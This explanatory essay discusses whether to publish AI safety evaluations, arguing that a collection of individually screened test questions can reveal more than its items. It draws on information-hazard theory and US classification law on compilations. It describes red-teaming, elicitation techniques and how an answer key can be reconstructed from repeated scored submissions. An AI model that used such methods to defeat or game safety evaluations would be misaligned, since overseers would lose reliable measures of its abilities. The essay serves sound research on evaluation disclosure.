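# Publishing AI safety evaluations: when a collection of test questions or red-team records is more dangerous than its parts

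## What safety evaluations contain and why publishing them is disputed

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or whether its safeguards hold. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Many of the tests cover biology, chemistry and computer security, where a capable model might help someone do harm on a large scale. Writing a good test of a dangerous subject requires expertise in it, so the questions, answer keys and records contain a lot of expert knowledge about what matters for causing harm. Researchers disagree about how much of this material to publish.

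The aggregation problem is the possibility that a collection is hazardous even though every item in it was judged safe to publish. Suppose specialists write four thousand multiple-choice questions on a dangerous subject. Two colleagues review each question, remove any that give away sensitive information, and put the rest online as a single download. But nobody checks what a reader could learn from the remaining questions together, such as which topics the specialists thought worth testing, which they skipped, and where they expected a person to get stuck.

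The example simplifies a real case. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 4,157 expert-written questions after screening them one by one, though they also discussed their biology topics with outside experts and took legal advice on whether the publication as a whole met US export-control rules. A legal review of that kind settles whether the law permits the release, which is a narrower matter than what a determined reader could piece together. Some groups do put a separate check between finishing a collection and releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a set of about 1,000 biological test prompts whose release was waiting on an "information hazard review". (The Forum is a consortium of AI companies.)

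### The layers of an evaluation

A safety evaluation has at least eight layers, and a publisher can release some while withholding others. An invented example makes the layers easier to distinguish. The growers at a giant-pumpkin show worry that a chatbot could coach a complete beginner to first prize, so they commission a test.

| Layer | What it is | In the pumpkin test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A description of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where they would get stuck | A beginner with one summer and good seed, whose fruit splits in August |
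| Choice of topics | The subjects the test covers, and how many questions each one gets | Ninety questions on splitting, ten on soil |
| Questions | The problems or tasks that the testers give the model | "A hairline crack appears near the stem. What should the grower do first?" |
| Answer key | The correct answers | The remedy, in one line |
| Grading rules | Instructions for marking answers that are not simply right or wrong | Two points for the remedy, a third for knowing when it fails |
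| Transcripts | Records of testers' conversations with the model | A champion grower's long exchange with the chatbot, follow-up questions included |
| Scores | The model's results, often next to those of people | 71% for the chatbot, 64% for experienced growers |
| Elicitation methods | Techniques for bringing out a model's full ability | A better prompt and a weather tool, which together raised the score from 50% |

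Evaluation designers usually start with a threat model and build the rest of the evaluation from it. Li and colleagues first described how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions the attacker might run into. A reader who has only the questions may still be able to guess the threat model.

Scores mean little without the grading rules behind them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The company compared the performance of people using the model with a 25% baseline for people who had only the internet, but did not publish the grading rules behind either figure. The answer key for a multiple-choice test is a string of letters, but for a test with open answers it overlaps with the grading rules, and "answer key" commonly covers both.

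Models can often do more than they show at the first attempt, so testers try to draw out their abilities, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, attach software tools, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on extra data. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step raised its performance significantly. A test without serious elicitation may therefore produce a reassuring score for a model that a more patient user could get much further with. A record of what worked is useful to the next tester, and to anyone else who wants the same ability from a similar model.

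### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

The Frontier Model Forum sorts evaluations in biology by method, and its three main methods serve for other subjects too.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a way of scoring answers, that testers use to compare models. Each question or task, together with its answer, is an item. Some benchmarks test factual knowledge, others give the model a job with many steps, and others measure how often it refuses harmful requests. Scoring is usually automatic, so testers can easily rerun a benchmark on every new model. When Ho and Berg reviewed the companies' latest reports in mid-2025, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The comparison works only if everyone uses the same items, so people share benchmarks as files, and the dispute over publication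 is sharpest for this kind of evaluation.

In red-teaming, a tester poses as someone with bad intentions and tries to get harmful behaviour out of the model, choosing each message in response to the last reply rather than following a fixed list. This helps find risks that nobody had thought of and shows how well safeguards hold up against a person trying to defeat them. The result is a transcript, and its sensitive part may be the model's own answer, which reviewers cannot screen in advance as they can a benchmark question. The more successful the test, the more harmful that answer is likely to be.

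An uplift study measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers typically divide volunteers at random, give one group the model and the other only ordinary resources such as web search, and compare the results. Of the three methods, this comes closest to measuring what policymakers want to know, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers who run or publish a realistic study of weapons development risk breaking national security laws or international treaties. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and must then argue that skill at the stand-in carries over to the real task.

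### Uplift, dual use and two kinds of hazard

Uplift is how much a source increases someone's ability to do a task. If 40% of beginners bake a decent loaf with web search, and 60% do with web search and a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is 20 percentage points. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the source and *p*₀ is the rate without it, uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, or *p*₁ / *p*₀ when stated as a ratio, which is 1.5 in this example.

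Uplift depends on the baseline *p*₀. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as what a model adds beyond the tools people already have. The same definition can be applied to documents. A published set of questions may be full of accurate and alarming facts and still provide no uplift, if its readers could have found those facts, and seen which mattered, just as easily without it.

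Something is dual use if people can use it for both good and harmful purposes. A locksmith's manual, for example, helps burglars as well as tenants who have lost their keys.

The other two terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. For example, if a family posts a photograph from the beach, a burglar who sees it could work out that their house is empty. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a danger, even when the facts are already known. For example, a neighbour might pin up a notice that the back gate at number 12 never latches, which any passer-by could have noticed but few had.

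The second idea matters more for evaluations, since so much of their content is already published. Bostrom argues that most of the countless ways to do harm are unpromising, so a person with bad intentions has to search for the few that would work. Anyone who picks those few out of the public record saves that person the search, even without adding new facts. Bostrom also warns that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can draw attention to it, because an adversary may infer from the secrecy that the idea is valuable.

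These definitions suggest that the layers of an evaluation described above are risky in different ways. An answer key is hazardous, if at all, mainly because of the facts in it. A choice of topics contains hardly any facts, so any risk comes almost entirely from where it directs attention. A reviewer who reads one question at a time would have trouble noticing that.

### Who wants the material

Ho and Berg ask who these evaluations are for, and say that a company can reasonably disclose different things depending on the answer. The evaluations have at least six audiences.

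Developers use the results of safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons. A developer that has the questions can also run a rival's test on its own model. But if it trains the model on the questions, either deliberately or because they were in text collected from the internet, a good score means very little.

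Outside evaluators want the questions, the elicitation methods and the grading rules, partly because they are short of time. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had one week in April 2026 to test two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that the model exceeded every expert human score on its fixed-question tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. Evaluators who could borrow a tested set of questions would have more time to test the model itself.

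Regulators need more than a score to judge whether a company's safety claim is true, but they may not need the additional information to be public. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

Academics have no such channel by default. If they have the full material, they can repeat a study, find its mistakes and build defences. Li and colleagues published their questions partly because they thought the lack of a public benchmark was holding back research on "unlearning", the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. The wider public has less use for four thousand technical questions than for the scores and enough detail about the method to judge whether the scores are credible.

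Would-be attackers might also use published evaluations. A beginner could use a list of topics to decide what to study and the answer key to check progress. Someone with more skill might fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, on the questions and answers. An expert would learn little from either approach, but might use the scores to find the most capable assistant. Much of the dispute is about how many such people exist and how much any of this would help them.

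Vetted recipients can sign an agreement, but all six audiences can read a public file. There are three positions on what to publish. The first is to have experts remove the items they consider sensitive and publish the rest. The second is to keep questions, answer keys, transcripts and elicitation methods private by default, because of the hazards that Shevlane and colleagues, among others, see in sharing them. The third is to disclose in tiers, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed in March 2025. The public would get general findings, trusted experts would get fuller detail, and the most sensitive parts would go only to those who must act on them.

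## How a collection can reveal more than its separate items

*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) describes a basic principle of intelligence agencies' work, which is that pieces of information of little or no use separately can become significant when someone combines them. For example, a child might notice a cake tin in the sink, a missing roll of tape and an aunt's car outside, and work out that there will be a birthday party, though each is unremarkable alone. If the same is true of test questions, reviewers can't just check them one at a time and publish whatever passes, because the collection may be more useful than the most useful question in it.

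In privacy, people usually call this the mosaic effect. One reading from an electricity meter reveals little, but a month of readings at 15-minute intervals shows when a household gets up and when it goes on holiday. Database researchers call it the aggregation problem. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguish two forms in *NCSC Technical Report 005*, a review for the US National Computer Security Center. In "data association", the pairing of facts is sensitive. A firm may not mind outsiders knowing its employees' names, or the salaries it pays, but it does mind them knowing who earns what. In "cardinal aggregation", the quantity is sensitive. One line of a staff telephone list is harmless, but the whole list shows how large each department is.

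### Six mechanisms

A set of evaluation questions can reveal more than its separate items do in at least six ways, and several may apply to the same set.

One way a collection can reveal more is through the experts' choice of questions, which shows which facts they think matter. For example, if a history course covers sixty topics but the last ten exam papers keep returning to the same eight, a student with one evening left knows what to revise, even though all sixty topics are in the textbook. The pumpkin test, with its ninety questions on splitting and ten on soil, could similarly lead a beginner who was about to spend the summer on compost to focus on splitting instead.

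Association is different because the new information comes from putting two facts together. The information scientist Don Swanson found a medical example in Raynaud's disease, which makes people's fingers and toes cold and numb because too little blood reaches them. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), he compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. The two groups of articles hardly ever cited each other, and nobody had published the inference that fish oil might help. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a later trial in which doctors at Albany Medical College gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. Swanson reported the doctors' conclusion that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of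 cold. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) lists six more links of this kind, including one between magnesium deficiency and migraine, for which more than twelve research groups later reported evidence.

Swanson and Smalheiser add that recognising such links takes a high level of expertise. A beginner with all 59 articles could easily miss the connection. But an exam question can reveal it by putting both subjects in one sentence, such as "Which dietary oil might help a patient whose fingers go numb in the cold?"

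People can also know every step of a procedure without knowing the order. To temper dark chocolate, a cook heats it to about 45°C, cools it to about 27°C and warms it again to about 31°C. A cook who knows the three temperatures but not their order can try all six arrangements in an afternoon. Ten steps have 3,628,800 arrangements, although common sense rules out most of them. Questions sorted by stage reveal the order, and so does a question that begins "After cooling the chocolate, ...". The order of steps also matters when testing AI agents that operate computers. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of 2,653 tasks, focuses on harm that often becomes apparent only over a series of steps.

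A complete collection is useful because someone gathering advice from scattered sources doesn't know when they have enough. A first-time camper who has read twenty web pages may still worry about having forgotten something. An experienced camper's packing list removes that worry, even if every item on it was already on one of those pages. Evaluation designers aim for completeness too. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that a set of evaluations cover as many plausible threat models as possible. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, warns that a traditional benchmark on a subject such as bioterrorism, published with its correct answers, would amount to a public "FAQ". Gaps can also be informative. Ashby and colleagues note that people draw inferences from absent data and from data that disappear over time. If a publisher numbers its questions and then removes 41 to 48, readers know roughly where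 the sensitive material was.

A fifth mechanism is correction. Published advice is often wrong, and a test can show readers which parts to ignore. Suppose a gardening quiz asks which of coffee grounds, pine needles, eggshells or sulphur will make soil noticeably more acidic. The answer is sulphur, and a gardener who sees the answer key also learns not to bother with coffee grounds and pine needles, which are both popular remedies. Ruling out eggshells is less instructive, since few people believed they worked. A wrong option corrects only readers who would otherwise have believed it, but good question writers try to choose options that readers would believe. Troubleshooting questions can be even more useful, because recipes describe what happens when things go right and rarely explain failures, such as why a loaf collapsed after twenty minutes.

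Finally, comparing scores can reveal answers that a publisher has withheld. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo illustrate the method with a salary database. Someone who can get the total of all salaries and the total without Adams can subtract one from the other to find Adams's salary. Bricman points out that the same method works on a test if people can submit answers repeatedly and see how many they got right. If changing one answer lowers the score, the old answer was correct. On a quiz with 100 questions and four options each, 201 submissions are always enough to recover the whole answer key.

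A single published table of scores does not allow this, but a breakdown by topic may still help. If the experienced growers' 64% on the pumpkin test breaks down into 100% on soil and 60% on splitting, a beginner learns that splitting is the harder topic.

### Two ways that item-by-item screening fails

A little notation helps to show what a reviewer can miss. Let V(S|B) be the uplift that a set of items S gives to a reader who already has background B, meaning everything the reader knows or can easily look up. If p(B) is that reader's chance of completing some task, then

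V(S|B) = p(B ∪ S) − p(B),

where B ∪ S is the background and the set together. This is p₁ − p₀ again, with the reader's background written in. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define the value of information in much the same way, as the improvement it brings to a particular decision.

A reviewer who screens questions separately estimates V({i}|B) for each item i and publishes the item if the estimate is below some threshold. This can fail because small harms add up. Suppose each of 500 items raises a reader's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, and the threshold is 1 point. Every item passes, but the collection raises the chance by 5 points. A reviewer who checked the total would catch this. But if ten publishers each released 50 of the items, each would find a total of only 0.5 points, and all ten collections would pass.

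*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposes protecting a database by defining the secret in advance and tracking how much of it has leaked, so that a user cannot extract it through a series of small requests. This works when a database handles queries one by one, but not for a downloadable file, where there are no separate requests to count.

Reviewers also have no realistic way to measure effects this small. For a task that 40% of people complete, an uplift study needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. To detect a 0.01-point improvement, it would need nearly 400 million in each group. Reviewers therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate the uplift from one such question.

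Screening items one at a time can also fail because items interact, so that V(S|B) is greater than the sum of the separate values V({i}|B). Chen and Waggoner call such items complements. Their example is a commuter who checks the temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense. Either number alone is a weak guide to rain, but rain is much more likely when the two are close.

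In an extreme case, someone must say whether two hidden coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) analyses the equivalent problem with two random bits, and gives a value of 0 for either bit alone and 1/4 for the pair. A reviewer who assessed the bits separately would therefore pass both under any positive threshold, however strict.

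*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for privacy, between cumulative risk and compositional harm. Risk is cumulative when each step adds some risk that someone examining that step could notice and correct. Harm is compositional if a reviewer would rightly find nothing wrong with any of the steps. For example, a person tells a friend something in confidence, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer.

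Items can interact even when they aren't logically connected, because people act only once they are sure enough. Suppose a pumpkin grower covers the plants whenever the chance of frost is above 30%, and currently puts it at 10%. A clue that raises the estimate to 18% doesn't change what the grower does, and neither does a second that raises it to 26%. After a third raises it to 34%, the grower covers the plants. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a small amount of information can be worth nothing for this reason.

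But this does not always hold. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information and on which information the person gets. A small amount is almost always worthless if the information suits the decision as badly as possible, but if it suits the decision as well as possible, even a small amount has value and further amounts bring steady or diminishing returns. Anyone who claims that a set of questions is harmless singly but dangerous together therefore has to show it for that set.

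One remedy for interaction is to judge each item against everything already released. For two items,

V({1, 2}|B) = V({1}|B) + V({2}|B ∪ {1}),

and the same pattern continues for longer lists. With the coins, the first passes at zero, and the reviewer stops the second because the pair's whole value now depends on it. This always gives the right total if the reviewer notices how a new item combines with the old ones, and that is a lot to ask. The 4,157 questions that Li and colleagues published form 8,638,246 pairs. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need about 72 working years, and there are nearly 12 billion groups of three.

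Suppose someone can learn the value of a set of items only by asking about that set. Chen and Waggoner prove that if the items are complements, no method can guarantee finding even a small fraction of the best available value without a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the collection. Real reviewers can do better because they understand the subject and can dismiss most pairs at a glance. Attackers face the same difficulty, usually with less expertise, but they need only one combination that works, while reviewers have to rule out all of them.

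### A search among four thousand papers

Selection is the easiest of the six mechanisms to quantify. Suppose a library has 4,000 papers on pumpkins and squashes, and 40 of them would help someone grow a giant pumpkin. Reading a paper takes 15 minutes. A beginner who reads everything needs 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. With a list of the 40 useful papers, the reading takes 10 hours. The list contains only the titles of papers that anyone can borrow, so a reviewer checking it for sensitive facts about pumpkins would find none.

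The information in the choice is surprisingly small. The number of ways to choose 40 papers from 4,000 is the binomial coefficient C(4,000, 40), and

log₂ C(4,000, 40) ≈ 319.

Specifying which 40 papers are on the list takes about 319 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. That is about as much storage as 40 characters of plain text.

Bits are a poor measure of usefulness, however. A list of 40 papers drawn at random also takes 319 bits to specify, but contains on average 0.4 useful papers. If the library had bound its papers into 100 equal volumes, and all 40 useful ones were in the same volume, naming that volume would take fewer than 7 bits and save the same 990 hours.

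Automated searches of the medical literature have had a similar problem. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested whether a computer ranking would have led from Raynaud's disease to Swanson's fish oil. When the researchers ranked candidates by the number of connections they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th. When they used a measure based on mutual information, roughly how much knowing one thing tells you about another, it dropped to 1,512th. The same change moved magnesium from 166th to 458th on the list for migraine. Someone who simply names fish oil saves the reader from working through more than a thousand other candidates.

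Hours saved are closer to what matters than bits are, but they still don't measure uplift, which is the change in the chance of success. A beginner with 100 hours to spare and no list could read 400 papers at random and find about four of the 40 useful ones. If growing a champion requires most of the 40, the list could raise the beginner's chance of success from almost nothing to a reasonable level. A retired enthusiast with 1,000 free hours could have read the whole library anyway, so the list would help them succeed sooner without making success much more likely. Someone with no garden can't grow a champion, so neither the list nor the library would help them.

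The 1,000-hour estimate is also based on a rather naive reader. Checking every title at ten seconds each takes about 11 hours. If that leaves 200 promising papers, including all the useful ones, reading them takes another 50 hours. The list now saves 51 hours, which is still worth having but is about a twentieth of the original figure. The saving therefore depends on what the reader could do without the list. For real evaluations, that is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what people can already find with search engines and AI models.

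### When the problem disappears

If nobody chose the items for their importance, a reader learns nothing from the choice, as with the random list of pumpkin papers. But releasing a random tenth of an expert-written test still reveals the experts' judgement about what matters, because they chose the questions before the sample was drawn. A sample of ten questions from the pumpkin test would contain about nine on splitting. Random selection also only prevents readers from learning from the choice of items, so a wrong option in a sampled question still corrects a reader's mistake as well as it did in the full test.

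Redundant items can make a collection worth less than the sum of its parts. Chen and Waggoner's commuter can learn from both a barometer and a cloudy sky, but the barometer is probably worth less to someone who has already seen the sky. Twenty questions that test the same fact in different words are worth about as much as one, so a reviewer who added up their separate values would overstate the harm about twentyfold.

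However, whether items are redundant depends on what they are used for. Chen and Waggoner find that, except in trivial cases, signals generally do not overlap like this for every decision. They also construct pairs of signals that overlap in one part and combine in another. Two baking questions could easily be like this if both included the same oven temperature and each included half of the timing.

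The uplift is also zero if the reader could have made the same selection unaided. A champion grower could name the 40 papers from memory. Bricman notes that prior knowledge is a matter of degree, and it affects more than the ability to search. A complete beginner might not understand the papers even with the list. The person who gains most is probably someone who can understand the papers but couldn't have picked them out.

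It is still hard to prove that a collection is safe, because there might always be a dangerous combination that nobody has thought of. That makes the mosaic theory a convenient argument for anyone who would rather not publish. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers the idea uncontroversial as a description of the world but observes that people usually offer it as an argument instead. Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" and criticises US agencies for applying it in ways that nobody could disprove. A claim about V(S|B) is easier to test, because the person making it has to specify the items, readers and task. Researchers could then give one group of volunteers the whole set and other groups parts of it, and compare how they do on a harmless task.

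## How secrecy law treats compilations of unclassified facts

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. When a government classifies a document, only people with permission may legally see it. Sometimes every fact in a document is unclassified but the facts together would help an enemy, and US officials have disagreed since the 1950s about what to do with such documents. Their rules, and the court rulings that followed, contain several tests that someone could apply to a set of evaluation questions.

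### The current US rule

The main rule is section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and is not "otherwise revealed in the individual items".

The standards for classifying a compilation are fairly demanding. Only an official with the authority to classify new information can make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans. The official must also expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

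For example, one order for extra sandwiches from a defence ministry's canteen means very little. A year of orders set beside a calendar of military operations might show that the planners always work late in the three days before each one. An official could classify the combined table because it reveals that pattern, which no single order does, but could not classify it just because of a general feeling that it was too informative.

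The order was still in force in late 2026. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, names the order as the source of the current rules. In November 2026, ISOO still listed a 2017 notice on classification by compilation among its current notices. According to the summary in ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, the notice explains when a compilation needs a new classification decision and who must make it.

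### Quist's case for restraint

Arvin Quist, the classification officer at the K-25 site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought officials should hardly ever classify compilations. His *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) gives two reasons. Classification is expensive, and the money is wasted if an adversary can gather the same facts without spying. Officials also lose credibility when they classify something anyone could put together, which makes it harder to protect the information that needs protecting. Quist restated the analysis in a later book chapter with the same title.

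Quist thinks much of the disagreement comes from confusing compilation with association. In an association, something generally harmless reveals a secret because of what it is linked to. The preceding chapter, *Classification of Associations of Information*, gives the example of a part that anyone can buy. Officials can't classify the part, but its delivery to a contractor whose only product is secret may reveal something about that product. Similarly, if an expert in a narrow field visits a secret site, the expert's name in the visitor log reveals that the field is relevant to the site's work, so experts visiting the Manhattan Project often travelled under assumed names. Quist accepts that officials may classify links like these.

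Quist defines a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing material, gathered from many sources into one document. Some compilations only put the original items in a more convenient form, and a clerk could make them. Examples are a map of land ownership drawn from public records and a table of road distances between cities. Others, such as technical handbooks and scientific review articles, have what Quist calls "substantive value added", because the compiler needed expertise to choose the items or to comment on their reliability.

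Under Quist's rule, officials should not classify a clerk's compilation if all its components, including any information that comes from their context, are unclassified. They should classify an expert's compilation if the expert's contribution is secret in itself or becomes secret when combined with the rest.

The rule for clerks' compilations rests on what officials call the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a secret into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares a secret to a photograph cut into a jigsaw. At least one key piece has to stay classified, or anyone could collect the pieces and reassemble the picture. So if every piece was correctly left unclassified, assembling them can't reveal a secret. If it does, someone wrongly left a piece unclassified, and the remedy is to classify that piece.

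This works only if reviewers are very thorough. Quist tells them to assume that each item's reader is highly qualified and knows all the related unclassified information. In effect, they must judge each item against everything already released, which is easy to get wrong when there are thousands of items.

Quist suspects that the Defense Department's procedures encourage mistakes of this kind. The department marks each paragraph of a document with its own classification, and a reviewer who considers paragraphs separately can miss what they reveal together. Quist wonders whether the department needs its theory of compilations partly to correct the resulting errors, but admits that this is an oversimplification. The Energy Department doesn't mark individual paragraphs in documents about nuclear weapons, partly because the sensitivity of one paragraph can depend on the others. A reviewer who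 screens a benchmark one question at a time can likewise miss what the questions reveal together.

### Adding up the damage

Quist also argues from arithmetic. US orders have three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do. Quist assigns a Confidential item a damage of 1 on an arbitrary scale. An unclassified item does no damage by definition, so its value is 0. However many unclassified items someone compiles, the total is

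0 + 0 + ... + 0 = 0.

This assumes that damages simply add up, which fails when items interact, as the two hidden coins did. It also treats "too little damage to classify" as "no damage". For classified items, though, Quist counts the smaller damages. A Secret item gets a damage of 100 and a Confidential item gets 1, so Quist concludes that 100 different Confidential items should in principle count as Secret. By the same reasoning, if an unclassified item did 0.01 of damage instead of none, 100 of them would count as Confidential.

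Quist drops the idea of promoting compilations of Confidential items to Secret because it would be unworkable. An employee cleared only for Confidential material might read one report with 60 such items and another with 50. Together, the reports would give that employee Secret information, although nobody had broken a rule by handing over either one.

A footnote weakens the zero-damage argument further. Quist concedes that the result may change if officials weigh risks against benefits. Suppose that releasing any one of 100 documents carries a risk of 1 and brings a benefit of 5. An official who considers them one at a time will release them all. If the risks are independent, they add up to 100. But if every document brings the same benefit, perhaps by settling the same historical question, the total benefit is still 5. (Quist writes of the risks and benefits "of classification", but the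 argument makes sense only for those of release.)

The footnote matters more for benchmarks than it did for Quist, because benchmark publishers do weigh risks against benefits. Researchers comparing two models probably gain much less from the four-thousandth question than from the four-hundredth. If the risk grows steadily while the benefit levels off, a publisher could be right to release 400 questions and wrong to release 4,000, even if no single question is more dangerous than the others.

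### Effort, quantity and two exceptions

Quist rejects a "substantial effort" exception, which would let officials classify a compilation because it took a great deal of work. The argument for the exception is that an adversary would have to spend the same effort, which might otherwise go into something worse. Officials already use this reasoning for scientific data, and Quist mentions a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years. But Quist argues that the reasoning applies to work that needs scientific expertise, not to tedious clerical work. Quist finds support in trade secret law and in most US copyright decisions up to that time, which did not protect a compilation merely because it took a lot of work.

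The list of 40 useful pumpkin papers saves a beginner up to 990 hours, or about half a person-year, so it would fall far short of the guideline. Quist's rule could still allow someone to withhold it, because choosing the 40 papers took expertise.

Classification is harder when it depends on how many items are compiled. Quist cites a hypothetical case from 1982 in which the location of one US missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. This leaves unclear whether the locations of 23, 498 or 499 silos would be classified. Some real guidance had the same gap. An inventory report on certain communications-security equipment was unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of the equipment at a facility was classified. Quist asks whether that means 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%. Choosing the number means deciding what is classified, which the staff who apply such guidance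 don't have the authority to do.

In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, had suggested that if enough routine shipping records would together reveal a secret total, officials must classify some of them, so that nobody could collect enough from unclassified sources. Suppose 400 of the 500 silo locations would reveal too much. Officials would then have to classify at least 101, leaving at most 399 for anyone to find. This prevents people from getting round a limit by publishing several shorter lists, but someone still has to decide how many locations are too many. It also means withholding some locations that are no more revealing than the others.

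The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, generally treats compilations of unclassified information as unclassified. Quist reports two examples of "some additional factor" that can change this: the fact that the information is complete for its purpose may be secret, or the fact that the compilation represents an official evaluation may be. A camper who finds an anonymous packing list doesn't know whether to trust it. If the mountain rescue service published the same list and called it complete, the camper would also learn that the service considers nothing to be missing.

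### What the courts decided

American judges have been more willing than Quist to let officials withhold compilations. Most of the cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to government records unless an exemption applies, such as the one for properly classified information.

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over alleged surveillance by US intelligence agencies. A federal appeals court let the government refuse to confirm or deny whether the National Security Agency had acquired their communications. In a passage that Quist quotes, the court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". The case supports the general idea of a mosaic more than any particular rule for compilations, because the dispute was about facts that the government had kept secret.

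In *Halperin v. National Security Council*, also from 1978, Morton Halperin sought the number and exact titles of two series of the council's memoranda, from January 1969 onwards. When the council refused, he asked for only the unclassified titles. The council refused again, arguing that together they would show foreign analysts which issues worried the United States and how it reacted to events. It conceded that releasing a few titles would do no harm. The court upheld the refusal, but left open a future claim for the unclassified titles in "scrambled" order and edited form.

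Quist thinks the dates and chronological order added substantive information, so the ruling fits the rule for experts' compilations. But scrambling the titles would have hidden only their order, and a reader could still have counted how many concerned each country, unless the editing removed that too. Shuffling the questions in a benchmark would hide the order of a procedure's steps but not which subjects the experts thought important.

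Quist found *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (Cowen, 1982) harder to accept. A reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman* had requested readiness ratings for all the Army's major combat units, a total of 168 battalions and separate commands. Each unit had four ratings, for personnel, training, equipment on hand and the condition of that equipment. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The regulation also contained a formula for combining them into ratings for larger formations. A lower court ordered the Army to release the ratings, partly because different people could each have asked for one unit's ratings. The appeals court reversed that decision. It accepted that the full set of 672 ratings had an "added factor" of sensitivity, because a reader could use it to work out the combat strength of the whole Army.

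Quist objects that nobody had added anything, since the Army's strength followed from the ratings. This is the main disagreement between Quist and the judges. A test that counts a compilation as revealing something new only when the conclusion can't be worked out from the items would exclude every clerk's compilation, while a test that requires only that no single item reveal the conclusion would include many ordinary tables. Executive Order 13526 requires that the relationship a compilation reveals not be revealed "in the individual items", which is closer to the judges' view.

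The lower court's point about separate requests also showed how much protecting a compilation depends on someone watching for attempts to assemble it. An Army general replied that officials would soon have noticed anyone trying to collect the ratings one by one, but the reporter had already obtained ratings by contacting Army installations informally. The Army also changed its regulation to classify the ratings for single units, as Quist would have advised from the start.

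The fourth case concerned the Defense Department's Technical Abstract Bulletins, which listed reports that were classified or had limited distribution. In 1976 a court had ordered the department to release the unclassified entries from the bulletins' indexes, and the department released the indexes in full. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, later asked for the bulletins themselves, and the department refused. Becker (1987), in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, accepted the department's theory that individually harmless entries could be harmful together. For example, an adversary might notice that a project had stopped appearing, infer that it had either failed or become more secret, and investigate it to find out which.

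Becker distinguished three ways the bulletins might do harm. The sequence of reports might be revealing, in which case the department could delete the dates. There might be so many entries that a reader could guess the whole picture despite the gaps. Or an expert might draw conclusions from several reports on related topics, and if that depended on the summaries, the department could release only the titles. Becker deferred to the department on how many entries would be too many.

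But Becker did not take the department's word for everything. The department's expert said that about 74% of the 12,334 entries in a 1983 computer file had summaries. The Quakers' expert said that very few entries in the bulletins did, and that a significant number of the entries were already in a public catalogue. The appeals court sent the case back to settle these facts, over the objection of one judge who thought the danger from the titles alone was enough. By then the department had replaced the bulletins with a version that omitted some information. Quist reports that the Quakers asked for the old bulletins with the same omissions, and that the lower court refused.

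### Why critics distrust mosaic claims

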